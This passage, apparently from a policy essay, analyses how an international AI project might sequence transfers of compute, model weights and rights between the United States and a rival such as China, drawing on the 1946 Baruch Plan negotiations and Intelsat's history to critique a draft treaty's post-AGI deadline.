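The last step would disrupt Chinese laboratories more than American companies, because the companies that Forethought suggests hiring to build the model are all American or American-owned. Such a company could end its own programme by signing a new contract and carry on with the same engineers, while a Chinese laboratory would have to stop work.

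Restarting would also quickly become harder. If the project's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has done, and the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, the project's effective compute would grow about 87-fold in two years. A rival that left at that point with its old chips and methods would be much further behind than when it joined.

Each side therefore wants the other to go first. The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument over the atomic bomb.

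### The American plan of 1946

American advisers proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The United States had a monopoly of both knowledge and plants, and the report treated the two separately. Under the plan, the Authority had to begin by getting control of uranium and thorium, because nothing else would work without that control. The advisers left the rest of the order to negotiation, including when the United States would hand over its bombs and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

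The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed releasing knowledge in categories, as the international Atomic Development Authority came to need it. The first talks would require mostly theoretical facts. These might shorten another country's bomb programme by a year or so, or might not shorten it significantly, because the country would still need years to build the plants. Meanwhile the American plants would stay where they were. If the whole effort collapsed, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

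AI makes early disclosure riskier for the leader. A rival that already has data centres could try out a new training method within days. The leader would still have more chips, but it could not count on the rival needing years to build facilities first.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history prepared for Congress, reports that the advisers did not want to write about stages at all, but the committee supervising them, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, insisted. One member, Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Another, General Leslie Groves, wanted detailed stages that would show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The advisers worried that this would imply distrust and make the plan look American, but they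 feared that somebody else would write the section if they refused.

This section of the Acheson-Lilienthal report was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet reader could conclude from it that Moscow would be at a disadvantage until the very last stage. The report also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's covering letter left that for the American government to decide later.

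### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the proposed Authority but added punishments for specific violations, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. He argued that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Acheson's committee and the advisers had unanimously opposed sanctions, which they thought unworkable.

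Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. He left the stages in between to the charter, proposed no dates, and did not define "effective operation". American compliance would be subject to "constitutional processes", and Baruch had assured the Senate that there would be no agreement without the consent of Congress. The Soviet Union could therefore carry out every early stage and still find that Congress refused the last one.

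On 1 July, less than three weeks after the speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

### Gromyko's reverse order

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out a system of control. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Wu notes that the Soviet side itself accepted that a ban would not guarantee a later agreement on control.

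Gromyko objected to the order and also refused to give up the veto, which the Soviet Union relied on because it was usually outnumbered at the UN. He told the Security Council in March 1947 that the control body would have a majority whose goodwill his country could not count on, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). He said this majority could make one-sided decisions and interfere in Soviet economic life, and he would not let it decide the fate of the Soviet economy.

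The Soviet Union had reason to worry about being outvoted. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report would have let the commission decide when each stage was complete and the next could begin, so the Soviet Union's opponents could have ruled that it had not yet done enough for the Americans to start disarming.

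American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. The Americans pointed out that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, which would remain after engineers took the weapon apart. The Soviet delegate would not discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons. A promise to destroy an AI model would raise a similar problem, because the chips, the training data and the engineers' knowledge would remain.

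The commission reported an impasse in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks that November.

### Would better terms have worked?

Some of the failure was avoidable. The United States promised to give up its bombs once safeguards protected everyone, but never said at what stage it would do so. The veto proposal also gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and the Americans did not explore which cases they meant. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion hardened. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the advisers, later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

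The contrary view is that Stalin would have refused any offer. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says documents from his personal archive indicate that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet inspection proposals support this view, since they allowed periodic visits to declared plants but almost ignored secret ones, terms no American government could have accepted. The Soviet Union was also three years from a bomb, while American estimates ranged from five to twenty-five years.

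The acceptance test helps separate the two arguments. Better terms can raise B, the value of the shared project, or reduce the risk of capture. But if A, the value of racing, is at least as high as B, the rival will tolerate no risk of capture, and no safeguard can persuade it to join. Stalin was probably in that position, because he expected to have his own bomb soon and joining would have meant letting foreign inspectors into a closed country.

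But American negotiators could not have known this for certain, and they never made an offer good enough to find out. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, calls their hope of Soviet agreement a "long shot". If they had offered a precise timetable for giving up the bombs and Moscow had refused, they would have lost little, because the United States would have kept its bombs. The offer would also have made the Soviet refusal harder to defend in public.

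Wu suggests that Stalin avoided bargaining from a weaker military position, and that Moscow delayed the later talks on limiting missiles until it had caught up. Beijing might likewise wait to negotiate if it thinks it will soon draw level, though by then Washington would have less of a lead to offer.

### Why Intelsat's allies accepted an unequal start

Intelsat is the main example of a leading state that took control first and gave much of it up later. The United States' allies accepted its predominance in 1964 in return for a commitment to renegotiate. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, they had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that European technology was not good enough.

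The commitment was fairly specific. The interim agreement required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements and the United States to convene a conference. It also set principles for those arrangements, such as letting every member contribute to policy. The report arrived in December 1968, and talks began in February 1969, the year the satellites first covered every continent. Members agreed a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The United States lost its voting majority, and Comsat, the American company managing the system, had handed over that role by 1979.

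The United States kept its word, but three years late. The 1964 agreement had aimed for permanent terms by January 1970, and the interim terms stayed in force during the delay. Its allies could accept the delay because a late agreement on satellites lost them money and influence but did not endanger them. They also kept some bargaining power, because the satellites needed ground stations in other countries and the United States wanted those countries as customers and Cold War friends.

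A state with far superior AI might need much less from its partners. Chip-making countries could threaten to withhold supplies in the early years, but that threat would weaken if the leader used AI to build up production at home. A rival, unlike Intelsat's European members, would also be waiting for terms from the state it feared most.

### A deadline that comes after AGI

Forethought's draft treaty copies Intelsat's two-part structure, with final arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. The members would have the full five years if AGI arrived in 2030, but only three if it arrived in 2042. The deadline would fall before AGI only if AGI arrived after 2045.

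Five years could be a very long time. Forethought itself discusses a scenario in which AI makes the economy double every year and algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If the doubling began when AGI arrived, the economy would be 32 times as large by the deadline, and the United States would have controlled most of the project's decisions throughout that growth.

The countdown could also start late, because the draft defines AGI as covering essentially all economically useful tasks. A system that outperformed every hacker, weapons designer and AI researcher would not qualify if human plumbers still cost less than robots. If members disagreed about whether a system qualified, an expert committee would decide. The draft does not specify who would appoint the committee, and the appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could presumably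 choose the experts.

The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the final arrangements needed the same two-thirds majority as an amendment, Washington could use its 52% to block every proposal. The interim terms would then probably continue, as they did at Intelsat, and Washington would have little reason to hurry.

A rival's obligations would begin much sooner, because the draft's limit on training applies from the start. China would therefore negotiate its permanent rights when it had the least to bargain with.

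Forethought is right that some questions, such as the division of profits in 2040, are better left until later. But protection against capture should not wait, because a rival needs it most during the years that the draft leaves to the interim terms.

### Small steps in return for small steps

The members could divide the transition into many exchanges, each too small to be worth cheating over. Suppose one side would gain 90 by taking everything the other hands over and giving nothing back, and that continuing with the project is worth 10 to it. In a single exchange, that side would gain more by cheating. If the members divide the transition into ten equal steps, cheating at any one step would gain it only 9, so continuing is the better choice.

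Dividing the transfer into steps works only if each step is small. If half the gain from cheating came from a single step, such as handing over the weights of the best model, that step would offer a cheater 45, and dividing up the rest would not help. Continuing to cooperate must also still be worth 10 after the final step, or each side will plan to cheat at the end.

The two sides would then have to agree on what counts as an equal step. On the earlier estimates, the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. If each 1% is a point, three obvious ways of moving national compute into the project give very different results:

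| First step | US points left outside the project | Chinese points left |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives up 10 points | 62 | 0 |
| Each gives up half | 36 | 5 |
| The US comes down to China's level first | 10 | 10 |

The first rule would disarm China completely while the United States kept most of its chips. The second would preserve the American advantage of about 7 to 1 at every stage, which is what the advisers of 1946 promised Americans, even though it sounds fair. The third resembles the order Gromyko proposed, and Congress would almost certainly reject it. As a compromise, both countries could give up compute at the same time, with the United States giving up a larger fraction of its compute than China at each stage, so that the ratio falls gradually.

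The rival would need to verify each step was complete before taking the next. It could do this reasonably well for chips, which inspectors can count, and for large data centres, whose power use is hard to hide. A sensible first step would be a joint register of advanced chips, which would serve the purpose intended for the uranium survey in 1946. Disclosures of knowledge are much harder to check. The rival could confirm that a training method worked, but could not rule out that the leader had kept back a better one.

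### Transfers at the same moment

If neither side will go first, they can try to act at the same time. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged captured spies on a bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam, where each could see the other's prisoner before releasing its own. Governments could exchange model weights in a similar way. Each would place an encrypted model on a guarded machine that both had inspected, run agreed tests on the other's model, and release its keys only when both were satisfied.

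Unlike a prisoner exchange, a simultaneous transfer of weights would leave the United States with a copy of the model it gave China. China would also have to verify that this was the best American model, because the leading laboratories have stronger models than those they release. Inspectors would need to search the records of recent training runs for one that the United States had not declared.

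The method works better for closing national programmes. Both sides could stop their largest training runs at the same hour, while inspectors at each site watched the power meters. Either side could still keep training at a hidden site, so the chip register would have to come first.

### Deposits that a cheat would lose

Each side could also leave something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking the schedule. If cheating gains G and the other side has a chance p of proving it and collecting the deposit, the deposit must be worth at least G/p, ignoring anything else the cheat would lose. With a gain of 9 and a 60% chance of proof, the deposit must be worth at least 15. If the final step offers a decisive advantage worth 90, the same chance of proof requires a deposit of at least 150, which is more than the advantage is worth.

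Deposits are therefore useful for early steps but poor protection for the last ones. The threat of losing money also does less to deter a state that expects to dominate the world economy. A better deposit would be something that helped the rival recover, such as chips held in a neutral country. If the leader cheated, the chips would pass to the rival, giving it more compute when it most needed it.

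The rival would have to verify that the depositor couldn't take the chips back or disable them remotely, and that the arbiter would release them after a breach. Europe's long argument over Russia's frozen assets suggests that governments find it much easier to hold another state's property than to hand it to the victim. The treaty would have to make the transfer automatic once the arbiter had found a breach, and even then a strong leading state might frighten the neutral host into delaying it.

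### Rights that begin before the dangerous models

The most direct way to fix the draft treaty's deadline is to bar the project from training a model above a set size until the rival's veto, keys, inspectors and share of the compute are working. The leader would then lose by delaying these measures, whereas under the draft it could gain.

The trigger should be something inspectors can measure in advance, such as the compute a training run will use. Nobody can confirm that AGI has arrived until it has, and by then the rival may have lost its chance to object. But a fixed compute limit would become looser every year. At the recent rate of improvement, a run of 10^27 operations would achieve after two years what would have taken 8 × 10^27 at signing, so the limit would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^26 to remain equally strict. The charter should include the schedule of reductions, because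 otherwise the majority could decline to lower the limit.

The rival would have to verify three things before the first large training run. The first is that its rights work in practice, which it could test by using its veto on a trial decision and its key on a small model. The second is that the planned run is no larger than the project declares. The third is that no company or agency in the leading state is training a larger model outside the project. This is the hardest to establish, and it matters most at the start, when private companies still hold the best models.

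Washington would object that the rule lets China delay the project. China could keep reporting faults in its keys or its data centre while its engineers secretly worked on a model. The charter could reduce this risk by defining each right precisely at signing and letting a neutral panel certify that it was working. Both sides would also have to stop large training runs during any delay and accept the same inspections. Stalling would then slow China's own AI development too, unless it had a hidden programme.

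Fixing these rights early would reduce the flexibility that Forethought wants. The members could limit this loss by agreeing in advance only on the protections against capture and leaving profits, new members and the choice of contractor for later talks. An American president would still give up the "favorable position" that the 1946 advisers thought the country needed in case the plan failed. The United States would have to accept that, if the project broke down halfway, China might be better off than when it joined.
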